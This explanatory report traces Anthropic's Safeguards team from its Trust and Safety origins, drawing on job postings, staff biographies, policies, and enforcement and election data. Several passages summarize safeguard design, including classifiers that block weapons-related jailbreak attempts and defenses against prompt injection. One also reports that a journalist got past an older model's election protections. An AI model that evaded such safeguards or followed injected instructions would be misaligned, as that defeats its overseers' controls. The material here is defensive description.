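# Anthropic's Safeguards Team: Its Origins in Trust and Safety and Its Organizational Structure

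## How Trust and Safety at Anthropic became Safeguards

Safeguards is the part of Anthropic that writes and enforces the rules for using the company's models and builds the protections that run while the models are in use. Anthropic called it Trust and Safety until around the start of 2025. The company appears never to have published a full organization chart, so the team's history has to come from job advertisements, policies, research papers and staff biographies. Many of the advertisements survive only as copies on other websites, with approximate dates or none.

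Anthropic was founded in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been vice president of research at OpenAI. According to Fortune, the need for more scrutiny of AI was central to the new company's founding. People use Anthropic's family of language models, Claude, directly as a chat assistant on Claude.ai or through products that other businesses build on Anthropic's API, which lets outside software send requests to the models.

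### Trust and safety, the Usage Policy and classifiers

Internet companies usually use "trust and safety" to mean setting rules for users and acting against abuse, which involves much more than removing offensive posts. Before heading Anthropic's team, Vinay Rao led groups at Airbnb, Stripe and Google that built safety systems for marketplaces, payments, advertising and web spam, according to Tech Policy Press' *Vinay Rao*. Colleen Mearn, another of the team's managers, ran YouTube's policy and enforcement on dangerous content and medical misinformation, then built the content moderation procedures of the audio app Clubhouse, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Colleen Reding Mearn*.

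Anthropic's Usage Policy, which sets out its rules for users, began as the Acceptable Use Policy. The version in *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective 15 September 2023, prohibited seven groups of content, including fraud, child sexual exploitation, deception, and threats or incitement to violence. Its specific bans included fake reviews, sports betting and academic dishonesty. Businesses also could not use Claude for political campaigning, covert surveillance or social scoring, or to decide automatically who gets a loan, a job or a home. If a business used Claude to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice, a qualified professional had to review the advice first. If Anthropic found a violation, it could warn the user, change the safety settings or suspend access. Anthropic renamed the policy in the first half of 2024. *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) used the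 old name when it was published on 16 February and the new one in an update on 28 May.

Staff cannot read every conversation, so Anthropic first screens them with classifiers, which are models that read prompts or answers and flag those likely to break a given rule. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers build one kind, meant to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. They write out categories of permitted content, such as "explaining high-school chemistry", and forbidden content, such as "purifying restricted chemicals". A language model then generates many examples of each, and the researchers train a second model to tell them apart. One classifier checks what the user sends. Another scores the answer while Claude is still producing it, and the answer stops if the score passes a set threshold.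 In automated tests on chemical weapons, a version of Claude with these classifiers blocked 95% of the attempts to trick it, against 14% without them. The classifiers also increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

Safety classifiers flag some harmless conversations and miss others they should catch. *Clio* (2024), a paper on a tool that groups conversations by topic, reports that Anthropic's classifiers flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Such mistakes are one reason a team like Safeguards employs human reviewers as well as engineers.

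### The team in 2023 and 2024

The earliest known record of the team is Anthropic's *Trust and Safety Threat Investigator* (2023), a job advertisement that a website for trust and safety professionals copied on 11 May 2023. Anthropic wanted someone "on the Trust and Safety team" to study individual cases of abuse, identify malicious actors, follow trends in misuse across the industry, work with engineers on tools to stop it, and draft new procedures for detection and response. The breadth of the job suggests a small team that was still developing its methods, though Anthropic gave no headcount.

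The Acceptable Use Policy described above took effect that September. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, part of an Anthropic submission to the UK government, describes how the company enforced it. The text is undated, but Anthropic wrote it while the policy still had its old name. Anthropic said it employed people "dedicated to and focused on" enforcing the policy and the terms of service. Automated systems tracked violations and acted when a user crossed certain thresholds. Human reviewers audited those systems and decided borderline cases, and an "enforcement team" regularly checked that the classifiers were sorting content correctly. Anthropic did not call these staff Trust and Safety in this passage, but their duties match. It was writing for a government interested in its safety practices, and it said it was still scaling up the tools and the team.

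By the beginning of 2024, enforcement had its own management. *Trust and Safety Enforcement Lead* (2024), which a job board posted on 9 January, describes a manager for the Anthropic analysts who review flagged activity. The lead would set targets for speed and accuracy, handle urgent cases at weekends, contribute to a report on violations every two weeks, give feedback to "the detection team" and work with Policy to revise the guidelines. Trust and Safety also included engineers. *Machine Learning Engineer, Trust & Safety* (2024), which a job board dated 10 March, advertised a role training models to detect harmful behavior.

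Policy work was dividing into specialties at about the same time. Around the spring of 2024, Anthropic advertised two policy jobs under the heading Trust & Safety. The *Policy Design Manager, Child Safety and Emotional and Psychological Harm* would draft and revise rules in a particular area, using what the enforcement and detection teams learned from real violations. Anthropic promised that the successful applicant would be "an early member of the team". The *Trust and Safety Responsible Deployment Policy Lead* would lead several policy staff in setting rules for sectors such as healthcare and finance and for outside developers.

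Anthropic separated writing the rules from enforcing them before it used the name Safeguards. The separation is plainest in another enforcement advertisement, which placed the job "on the Policy Enforcement team" and told applicants they would work closely with "the Product Policy team". A second copy of the advertisement was online by July 2024. Although job advertisements are weak evidence of what a new hire will end up doing, they are better evidence of the teams around the vacancy, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to name teams that didn't exist.

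### When the name changed

Anthropic was still using the name Trust and Safety in December 2024. *Clio*, published on 18 December, described how designated members of "our Trust and Safety team" reviewed suspicious groups of conversations. Two days later, a job board posted another copy of Anthropic's job listing *Machine Learning Engineer, Trust & Safety* (2024).

The new name appears by 31 January 2025, when Sharma and colleagues signed their paper "Safeguards Research Team, Anthropic". This research group could have had the name before the wider team did. Anthropic's *Safeguards Account Abuse Lead* (2025), posted on 13 February, mostly removes that doubt, because protecting accounts and preventing financial abuse is ordinary trust and safety work. On 27 February, Anthropic (2025) updated its Transparency Hub, which describes its practices, to say that "Anthropic's Safeguards Team" builds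 the detection and monitoring for its Usage Policy.

The public change therefore falls between mid-December 2024 and mid-February 2025, and probably before the end of January. Inside the company it could have come somewhat earlier, since a paper published on 18 December contains wording its authors settled on before that. Several later traces of the old name do little to widen the window:

- The job board Simplify still had Anthropic's *Machine Learning Engineer* (2025) under Trust & Safety on 22 January.
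- A copy of Anthropic's *Machine Learning Engineer, Trust & Safety* on the site data.org gave 21 February as the deadline for applications.
- An advertisement in which Anthropic sought an engineering manager for "our Trust & Safety organization" was still on a job board in March.

All of these are copies on other companies' sites, which can stay up long after Anthropic has changed the original.

There is no known announcement of the new name or stated reason for it, though one may exist. Without it, any explanation of why Anthropic made the change would be a guess.

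Anthropic kept using the old name in places. In January 2026 its careers page still listed these jobs under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", and the same label heads a later version of its advertisement for *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards*. As late as July 2026, an advertisement for a Safeguards job involving child safety reporting included reporting trends in misuse to "Policy, Legal, and Trust & Safety leadership". Whatever its origin, the label is useful because an applicant from another internet company would recognize "trust and safety" but might well not recognize "safeguards".

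### One advertisement in three versions

Versions of Anthropic's advertisement for software engineers survive from before, during and after the name change, and they offer a limited way to check whether the work changed too. The oldest, *Software Engineer, Trust & Safety*, is probably from 2023 or early 2024. A transitional version, *Software Engineer, Safeguards*, has the new title but still uses the old name in its text. A later version of *Software Engineer, Safeguards* uses the new name in both.

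| | Trust and Safety version | Transitional version | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team in the title | Trust & Safety | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Name for the person hired | "trust and safety software engineer" | "trust and safety software engineer" | "software engineer on the Safeguards team" |
| Experience | 2–3 years, as an analyst, data scientist or software engineer | 3–10+ years as a software engineer | 5–10+ years as a software engineer |
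| Technical skills | SQL, Python, data mining tools | SQL, Python, data analysis tools | Python, TypeScript |
| User reports of abuse | Analyze them and build models to find similar cases | Analyze them | Analyze them |

Anthropic changed what it called the person hired but kept the rest of the role description word for word. In all three versions, the engineer is to "monitor models, prevent misuse, and ensure user well-being", build systems that detect unwanted model behavior and prevent disallowed uses, and enforce "our terms of service and acceptable use policies". Anthropic kept that last phrase even after it no longer had an Acceptable Use Policy. Two of the five listed duties also stayed the same: building monitoring for API customers, and passing patterns of abuse to Anthropic's researchers, who use them to "harden models at the training stage".

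Between the oldest version and the transitional one, Anthropic changed the job while still calling the engineer a trust and safety engineer. It asked for more experience, added infrastructure and defenses "that work at scale", and dropped the task of building machine learning models from user reports. These changes made the job more senior and more about large systems, as one would expect at a company with a growing number of users. When Anthropic later replaced the phrase "trust and safety engineer", it left the list of duties unchanged.

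The advertisement for machine learning engineers went through the same stages. A transitional copy of Anthropic's *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards* still calls the job "Trust and Safety Machine Learning Engineer". The later version changed this to "Safeguards Machine Learning Engineer" but kept the task of training models to detect harmful behavior. By August 2026, the newest copy of Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* no longer listed the analysis of user reports but kept the old description of the role.

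Recruiters reuse text, and some of these sentences may have survived because nobody had a reason to rewrite them. The comparison also covers only two engineering jobs. It is good evidence that those jobs carried over from Trust and Safety to Safeguards, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic added other work to the team under the new name. The research group that signed *Constitutional Classifiers* may be an example.

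### Who has led the team

A more direct link between the two names is that Vinay Rao led the team under both. The Org's *Vinay Rao*, a profile on a site that collects company charts, lists Rao as Head of Trust and Safety at Anthropic from September 2023, the month the Acceptable Use Policy took effect. Tech Policy Press gives Rao's former title at Anthropic as Head of Safeguards, with responsibility for developing detection and enforcement systems. Rao has since become chief technology officer of ROOST, an organization that builds open-source tools for safety teams. Neither biography gives a departure date. The Org's heading calls Rao an "Advisor at Anthropic", which may reflect a period between the two jobs or may be an error.

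Alex Sanderford, who ranked below Rao, was Head of Trust and Safety Policy and Enforcement, according to Aspen Digital's *Alex Sanderford*. Sanderford had set up TikTok's policy group on integrity and authenticity, and at Anthropic also led a working group on elections. The title put one manager in charge of both writing and enforcing rules, although the 2024 advertisements describe these as separate teams. No later title for Sanderford has turned up. The McCourt School of Public Policy describes Mearn as heading "Safeguards Enforcement and Operations", which partly overlaps with Sanderford's role, but it is unclear whether Mearn took over any of Sanderford's job.

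Dave Orr has led Safeguards since mid-2025. In *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, an undated recruiting post on an online forum, Orr described "leading the Safeguards team" after joining the company a few weeks earlier from Google DeepMind, where Orr had worked on similar problems. Orr wrote the post after Anthropic switched on stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, and still had "Anthropic Safeguards lead" on a forum profile in September 2026. If there was a gap between Rao's departure and Orr's arrival, it is not public who ran the team in the meantime.

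Press coverage has sometimes given Orr's title to someone else. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East ran the headline *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. The article itself correctly calls Sharma head of the safeguards research team, which produced *Constitutional Classifiers* and is only one part of the organization Orr leads.

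## What job postings show about the team's divisions

Most of what is public about the rest of Safeguards comes from jobs that Anthropic advertised in 2025 and 2026. In August 2026, when Anthropic was looking for a head of policy design for "societal harms", it told applicants that Safeguards "builds the policies, evaluations, and detection and enforcement systems" that limit how people can use Claude. According to the postings, Safeguards includes policy designers, enforcement staff, several groups of engineers and a threat intelligence team. Product managers and data scientists also work on Safeguards, though they may belong to other departments.

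A job dated by a copy may have opened weeks or months earlier.

### How policy design and enforcement split the work

Policy designers write the Usage Policy and the guidance on applying it. Anthropic's spring 2026 posting for a *Policy Design Manager, Age-Appropriate Design* lists the duties as "developing usage policies, clarifying enforcement guidelines, and advising on safety interventions". The head of policy design would work with the team to "draw the boundaries between what is and is not allowed", and then work with research, product and engineering staff.

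Enforcement analysts apply those rules to real accounts. In Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026), published on 10 July, the analyst reviews flagged content and accounts, decides what to do, records the decision and escalates cases that are new, unclear or severe. The analyst also gives policy designers "detailed feedback" on gaps in the rules that real cases have exposed. Analysts tell engineers and data scientists about the classifiers' mistakes to help them improve precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real violations that get flagged). For example, if a classifier kept flagging computer security students' homework, an analyst could ask policy designers for a clearer rule and tell the engineers that the classifier was too broad.

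Anthropic's *Safeguards Analyst, User Well-being*, copied in June 2025, included feedback to policy design "based on real enforcement scenarios". Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026), published a year later, contains the same phrase. Anthropic may have reused the text, but it has described the arrangement consistently enough that the two groups probably work this way.

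The split between policy and enforcement isn't complete. In April 2025 Anthropic advertised for an integrity and authenticity analyst who would "function both as a policy owner and develop the enforcement strategy". Anthropic's *Safeguards Policy Analyst, Fraud & Scams*, copied in May 2026, also combines the two jobs. The analyst drafts the fraud rules, writes the guidelines behind the classifiers, designs the review process and decides how to trade precision against recall. By the summer, other work in integrity and authenticity looked more divided. The enforcement analyst advertised in July would send policy gaps to the policy design team, and the head of policy design would manage the team responsible for election integrity. Policy and enforcement staff also share on-call duty, according to two postings from March and April 2026.

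### Divisions by type of harm

Anthropic divides both policy design and enforcement by type of harm, and its hiring for user well-being shows the divisions becoming narrower. In June 2025, it sought an analyst who would start with child safety and might later take on other areas. By April 2026, it was seeking a *Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse* to cover human trafficking, sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), image-based sexual abuse, bullying and harassment. This analyst would build ways to detect and review such cases, and would have to distinguish permitted adult content from exploitation. The analyst would also work with hotlines and charities so that Anthropic could refer urgent cases to people able to help.

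Child safety had its own posting by July. In Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026), the analyst manages the daily review of suspected child sexual abuse material and is the main contact for the "review partners" who look at it. The analyst also coordinates reports to outside bodies such as NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation reports. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, User Well-Being*, copied in early September 2026, is for a manager of the staff who enforce the rules on child safety, mental health, exploitation and age assurance (checking whether users are old enough).

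Policy designers for user well-being also deal with harms that can occur without a malicious user, where the person at risk may be the one talking to Claude. Anthropic's job posting *Policy Design Manager, User Well-being*, copied in September 2025, covers mental health, delusions, emotional attachment and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The integrity and authenticity analyst works on influence operations, which use fake or coordinated accounts to sway public opinion, and on election interference. The job also covers abuses such as stalking, profiling and surveillance. Anthropic warned applicants that they might have to work weekends and holidays, especially around major elections.

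Anthropic has separate postings for policy and enforcement jobs on chemical weapons and explosives. Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*, copied in January 2026, describes a job designing tests of what models can do in this field and working out how people might misuse them. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026), from July, describes a job enforcing the Usage Policy. That month, Inference Jobs' *Safeguards (Trust & Safety) Jobs* listed separate enforcement analyst jobs for biological harms and for radiological and nuclear harms. On 21 August, Anthropic added a policy job, *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026). Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* also listed an Anthropic enforcement analyst job covering violence and extremism.

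Frontier model abuse is different because it partly harms Anthropic itself. Its main form is model distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model to copy some of its abilities cheaply. In March 2026, Anthropic advertised for a *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, Frontier Abuse Enforcement* to take charge of finding and stopping "actors who misuse Anthropic's models to train competing AI systems". The lead would work with lawyers on breaches of contract and intellectual property, and assemble evidence for formal action.

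Account abuse is an exception to the division by harm, since it concerns how people get and keep access to Claude, whatever they use it for. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Account Takeover & Credential Abuse* (2026) places the job "on the account abuse team". Anthropic published it on 13 July, the same day as *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026). Inference Jobs also listed an analyst job on ban evasion, where people return after Anthropic has removed them.

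Anthropic published the integrity, cyber and child safety postings within 40 minutes of one another on 10 July. Five days later, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent dangerous misuse. Anthropic evidently planned to expand enforcement in many areas at once.

### Enforcement operations and safety evaluations

Some enforcement jobs cover every type of harm. One is the *Enforcement Operations Lead*, which Anthropic advertised in spring 2026. The lead manages the outside companies that review content for Anthropic, supplies enforcement figures for reports to regulators, and oversees both copyright enforcement and the review of content that users report. One aim of the copyright work is to reduce false alarms. At the time, some of the reporting still ran on spreadsheets, which Anthropic wanted to replace.

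Anthropic's March 2026 job posting for a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* describes work that is closer to quality control than enforcement and concerns the models more than the users. The analyst runs tests before and after a launch, looks for places where a new model behaves worse than the last one, and gets other teams to fix the problems. The analyst also keeps the tests hard enough to be informative as models improve.

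The operations posting mistakenly repeats the role description from the safety evaluations posting, including the reference to an analyst "focused on Safety Evaluations". Only the list of duties describes the operations job, so the duties in a posting are better evidence than the general paragraph above them.

### Engineering

The software engineers who build the monitoring systems also connect them to human review. In the January 2026 version of the job posting, Anthropic wanted these engineers to show suspicious behavior on internal dashboards, where analysts could check it by hand.

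Machine learning engineers build the classifiers. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025), first published on 9 October, names a "Safeguards ML team". Its members also look for harm spread over several exchanges, such as a coordinated cyberattack in which each request looks harmless alone. They defend AI agents against prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in a web page or document for the agent to follow. In a separate hiring post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, Orr sought machine learning specialists and managers to work on the most serious risks.

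Infrastructure engineers build the platform that runs classifiers and safety tests, both in real time and in large batches, according to Anthropic's job posting *ML Infrastructure Engineer, Safeguards*, copied in January 2026. The platform has to be fast enough for live conversations and able to return to an earlier version if an update fails. Anthropic's *Privacy Research Engineer, Safeguards*, from the same month, covers techniques for protecting users' private data that models might encounter.

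The Safeguards Intelligence team builds tools for understanding abuse that Anthropic hasn't seen before. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Data Intelligence*, copied in October 2025, describes systems that find new patterns without labeled examples. The engineer would work with data scientists to follow trends in use and with threat investigators to improve the investigators' tools. The team supports investigations, but the posting doesn't identify it as part of Threat Intelligence.

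Safeguards Labs, which Anthropic called "a new team" in spring 2026, tries out ideas that aren't ready for regular use. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, from April, describes how an idea becomes a working safeguard:

1. A research engineer chooses a problem, such as identifying accounts that belong to one malicious organization.
2. The engineer builds a prototype and tests it on records of past use.
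3. The team may then try it on a small part of live traffic.
4. If it works, another Safeguards team takes it over and runs it in production. If it doesn't, the engineer drops it.

Anthropic planned about three researchers for every software engineer in Labs. The software engineers' job is to turn "promising prototypes into reliable, production-grade safeguards", according to Anthropic's *[Pipeline] Software Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, copied in May 2026. Recruiters often use "pipeline" for a posting that collects candidates for future openings, so there may have been no vacancy at the time. It is also unclear how Labs relates to the older Safeguards Research Team, which Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Safeguards* placed in the "broader safeguards organization" in March 2025.

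Anthropic has changed where it lists some of these jobs. In January 2026, its careers site listed the jobs for software, machine learning, infrastructure and privacy engineers under Safeguards. By 7 March, *Join our team*, Anthropic's full list of openings, grouped all four with the research jobs. The list has no headings, but the August record of the machine learning job confirms that its department was "AI Research & Engineering". On 4 April, Anthropic still grouped the engineers working on account abuse, Safeguards infrastructure and data with the policy and enforcement staff. The change could mean that some engineers now report to research managers, or Anthropic may have moved only the advertisements, to where machine learning engineers were more likely to look.

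### Threat intelligence

Threat intelligence has its own postings. Enforcement analysts mostly start with flagged activity, while threat investigators look for the people behind serious misuse, including those the existing systems have missed. Anthropic's *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards*, copied in September 2025, describes the job as "conducting investigations around adversarial actors, identifying vulnerabilities, and developing novel detection techniques". The investigator would also write reports on new methods of attack and exchange information with investigators elsewhere.

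These jobs also specialize by type of harm. Anthropic's *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator*, copied in January 2026, and *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator*, dated 7 March 2026, both place the job on "our Threat Intelligence team". CBRN-E stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. The 4 April list includes a third investigator job, for influence operations. Cybersecurity and chemical weapons thus each have people in policy design, enforcement and threat intelligence.

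The boundary between Threat Intelligence and enforcement is less clear for distillation. Anthropic's *Technical Scaled Abuse Threat Investigator* posting, copied in January 2026, assigns distillation to Threat Intelligence, along with fraud and mass account creation. Two months later, Anthropic advertised for someone to head enforcement for frontier abuse and turn leads from investigations into a regular review process. It seems that the investigator finds and studies a case, and the head of enforcement acts on it and sets up a way to catch similar ones.

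Anthropic has a second group with almost the same name. The April posting *Security Engineer* (2026) advertises a job in the "Threat Intelligence function" of the Detection & Response team. That group watches for governments and criminals who want to attack Anthropic, while the Safeguards team investigates people who misuse Claude.

### Product managers and data scientists

Product management is the clearest case of people in another department working on Safeguards. Anthropic's posting *Product Manager, Safeguards*, copied in January 2026, makes the manager responsible for the "design, development and deployment of Safeguards systems" on Claude.ai, the API and outside cloud services. Anthropic filed the job under "Product Management, Support, & Operations". The March list groups two more Safeguards product manager jobs, one of them for privacy, with the other product jobs. By July, refresh.cv's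 *Anthropic open jobs* included another, for "Rare Harms".

It is less clear whether data scientists belong to Safeguards. In enforcement postings, analysts are expected to "partner with Engineering and Data Science teams". This is weak evidence that data scientists are outside the team, because the same phrase includes engineers, at least some of whom belong to Safeguards.

The data scientists have their own team. Anthropic's *Data Scientist, Safeguards* advertises for "an early member of our Safeguards Data Science and Analytics team" who would study users' behavior, define measures of success and test changes through experiments. In mid-2025, another copy of the posting still had the old abbreviation "T&S" in the team's name.

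Some evidence suggests that this team belongs to a central data science department. Anthropic's *Data Scientist, Marketing* posting, filed under "Data Science & Analytics" in January 2026, opens with almost the same sentence as the Safeguards posting, which suggests that one department wrote both. The April list also groups data scientists separately from Safeguards, although it includes no Safeguards data scientist. Most likely, the team works full time on Safeguards but belongs to the data science department. A posting that gave the manager's title could settle the question.

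### What the postings leave out

The table gives the department under which Anthropic filed each kind of job, where its careers site or list of openings makes that clear.

| Unit | Main task | Department | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy design | Write and interpret the rules | Safeguards | Age-Appropriate Design, spring 2026; Societal Harms, Aug 2026 |
| Enforcement | Review flagged activity and act on it | Safeguards | Cyber Harm, 10 July 2026; Child Safety, 10 July 2026 |
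| Enforcement operations | Manage outside reviewers, regulatory reports and copyright | Safeguards | Operations Lead, spring 2026 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models before and after launch | Safeguards | Safety Evaluations, March 2026 |
| Software engineering | Build monitoring and automated enforcement | Safeguards, then research | Software Engineer, Jan 2026 |
| Machine learning | Train classifiers and defend agents | Safeguards, then research | ML/Research Engineer, 9 Oct 2025 |
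| ML infrastructure | Run classifiers at scale | Safeguards, then research | ML Infrastructure Engineer, Jan 2026 |
| Safeguards Intelligence | Build tools to find new kinds of abuse | Unclear | Data Intelligence, Oct 2025 |
| Safeguards Labs | Develop and test prototypes | Unclear | Research Engineer, April 2026 |
| Threat Intelligence | Investigate serious misuse | Safeguards | Scaled Abuse, Jan 2026; CBRN-E, 7 March 2026 |
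| Product management | Plan and launch safeguards | Product | Product Manager, Jan 2026 |
| Data science | Measure misuse and how well safeguards work | Probably data science | Data Scientist, 2 June 2026 |

A posting is evidence that Anthropic wanted to hire someone, but it doesn't show whether anyone took the job. One copy of the data scientist posting is marked as closed, which could mean Anthropic filled the job, withdrew it or paused hiring. Anthropic advertised the job again in June 2026, perhaps to hire a second person or to fill the same opening.

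Postings also don't show how large a unit is. The group of openings that includes policy, enforcement and threat intelligence grew from 14 on 7 March to 20 on 4 April, but one opening can cover several hires. An outside count by Inference Jobs, which totaled 29 in July, included jobs at OpenAI and the music company Suno.

Reporting lines are mostly missing too. The user well-being lead would manage a team, but the posting doesn't list who the lead reports to. Colleen Mearn's title, head of Safeguards Enforcement and Operations, would fit someone in charge of both the enforcement analysts and the operations lead, though the postings don't name any managers. Safeguards may also have divisions that aren't in the table, because the postings only cover units that were hiring.

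## What Anthropic reports about how the team works

Anthropic's fullest published account of how work passes between these jobs is *Building safeguards for Claude* (12 August 2025), which follows the work from writing the rules to investigating people who break them. According to Anthropic, Safeguards brings together experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, though the job postings suggest that the product managers and data scientists report to other departments.

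The post ends with an invitation to apply for jobs. Most of it describes how the process is supposed to run, with only a few examples of a finding at one step leading to a change at another.

### From writing rules to investigating misuse

When Safeguards staff write the Usage Policy, they use what Anthropic calls the Unified Harm Framework to consider five dimensions of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy (people's ability to make their own choices). They use it to think through what could go wrong, how likely misuse is and how many people it could affect, not to calculate a score. A romance scam, for example, costs victims money but can also harm them psychologically, which a rule about financial loss alone might miss.

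The team checks its rules through policy vulnerability testing. Outside experts in subjects such as terrorism, child safety and mental health help identify areas of concern. Testers then give Claude difficult prompts in those areas and compare the answers with the policy. A bad answer can lead Anthropic to change the rule, the model's training or the systems that detect violations.

Safeguards advises on training, but Anthropic's fine-tuning teams carry it out, adjusting a model's behavior after its initial training. The two sides discuss what Claude should and shouldn't do. If Safeguards finds harmful answers, the fine-tuning teams can update the reward models, which score Claude's answers during training. For a model already in use, Anthropic can instead change the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives with every conversation. Safeguards also passes on advice from outside. ThroughLine,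 a crisis support organization, helped it work out how Claude should respond to people at risk of self-harm, so that Claude wouldn't simply refuse to talk to them.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it follows the Usage Policy when requests clearly violate the policy, when they are ambiguous, and in long conversations. Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grading. Anthropic also tests for political bias by comparing how Claude responds to prompts that express opposing views. Anthropic doesn't say which function runs these tests, though its 2026 job posting for a safety evaluations analyst places at least some of the work in enforcement.

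Testing can lead to new enforcement measures before anyone misuses a product. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before the launch, it built new ways to detect such misuse and added the option to disable the tool for suspicious accounts.

Once a model is in use, several classifiers can monitor a conversation at the same time, each for a different kind of harm. If one detects a likely attempt to write malware, Anthropic's systems can add instructions to the system prompt during the conversation, which Anthropic calls response steering. Claude may still answer, but under stricter instructions. In a narrow set of cases, the systems stop Claude from answering at all. If violations form a pattern, Anthropic can also warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account.

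Some abuse is only visible across many conversations. To find it, Anthropic uses what it calls hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes each interaction and the system then analyzes the summaries from one account together. A hundred political comments that look harmless individually might together be an influence operation. Threat intelligence staff also compare accounts with normal patterns of use and follow outside sources such as hacker forums.

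Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, an undated page, divides the investigators' work into steps:

1. Detect: they find suspicious activity through detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources.
2. Investigate: they review what the person or group was doing and how.
3. Attribute: they work out who was responsible, if the evidence allows it.
4. Disrupt: they ban the accounts involved.
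5. Strengthen: they use the findings to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards.

Anthropic adds a sixth step, sharing relevant findings with governments, other investigators and the public. The enforcement team gives the investigators leads, and the investigators' findings go back to the people who write rules and build classifiers.

The published investigations show why banning accounts isn't enough. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) described a group it calls GTG-20006 under the heading "Russian espionage". The group used AI to automatically rebuild and redeploy its hacking tools whenever security software detected them. A ban would cut the group off from Claude but leave it with the tools it already had, so other defenders also need to know how the method works.

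### Elections

Anthropic has documented nearly every step of its election work. In 2024, it banned all political campaigning with Claude, including promoting a candidate or asking for votes, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024). That May, it added rules on influence campaigns, voter targeting and impersonation. It also ran more than a dozen rounds of policy vulnerability testing, and during the US election period it tested daily how Claude responded to misinformation.

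One of the team's testing partners was the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. The two looked at when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner to Claude.ai that pointed people looking for election information to sources such as TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter service.

In August 2025, Anthropic presented the banner as a result of this testing, but its 2024 review lists directing voters to TurboVote among the plans it had outlined that February. The testing may have happened before that February, or it may have shaped a banner that Anthropic already meant to build. Another change more clearly followed from a specific problem. When France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, Claude didn't know the new dates because its training data ended in April, so Anthropic stated the cutoff more clearly in the system prompt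 and the banner.

Enforcement was a small part of the work. Anthropic took about 100 election-related actions worldwide over the year, including warnings and bans. In the US, most violations it found involved political campaigning.

By April 2026, Anthropic had changed its rule on campaigning. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a ban on *deceptive* campaigns and treats "creating campaign content" as a legitimate request. Some of what broke the rules in 2024 was therefore allowed by the time of the midterms, so violation counts from the two elections aren't comparable.

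The 2026 tests checked whether Claude refused 300 harmful requests and helped with 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. The scores fell to 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet in longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. After release, Anthropic used classifiers to find possible violations, and its threat intelligence team investigated coordinated abuse.

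That September, Anthropic reported disrupting an operation that used Claude to write for about 70 fake news outlets, according to *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). More than 250 fake accounts spread the material through comments. The operation worked for commercial clients and targeted several countries, including the US. Stokel-Walker also reported getting past the election protections of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

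Anthropic also measured how ordinary people used Claude before the midterms. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published on 14 October, covers 250,000 conversations that the company analyzed with Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio. They were a random sample of US conversations on Claude.ai from 21 to 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). The percentages in the table are shares of all the conversations, whatever their subject, and the counts are calculated from those percentages.

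| Conversations | Share of all US Claude.ai conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,400 |
| About elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Breaking the election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

EconoTimes reports that the figure for voting advice is the upper end of Anthropic's 95% confidence interval. The best estimate is therefore lower. The figure for violations looks small partly because most conversations with Claude weren't about elections. If all the violations were in conversations about elections, they made up about 0.4% of those. Five conversations are also too few for a precise estimate. The sample left out businesses using the API, and a count of individual conversations could miss a coordinated campaign in which each request looks ordinary.

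Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of US Claude.ai conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The share about elections or voting was about ten times as high as in late September. Anthropic said misuse "remained rare".

### What the ban figures measure

Anthropic publishes enforcement totals for each half-year in its Transparency Hub. The latest, posted in July 2026, cover January to June of that year. The table compares them with those for the second halves of 2024 and 2025.

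| | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,500 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
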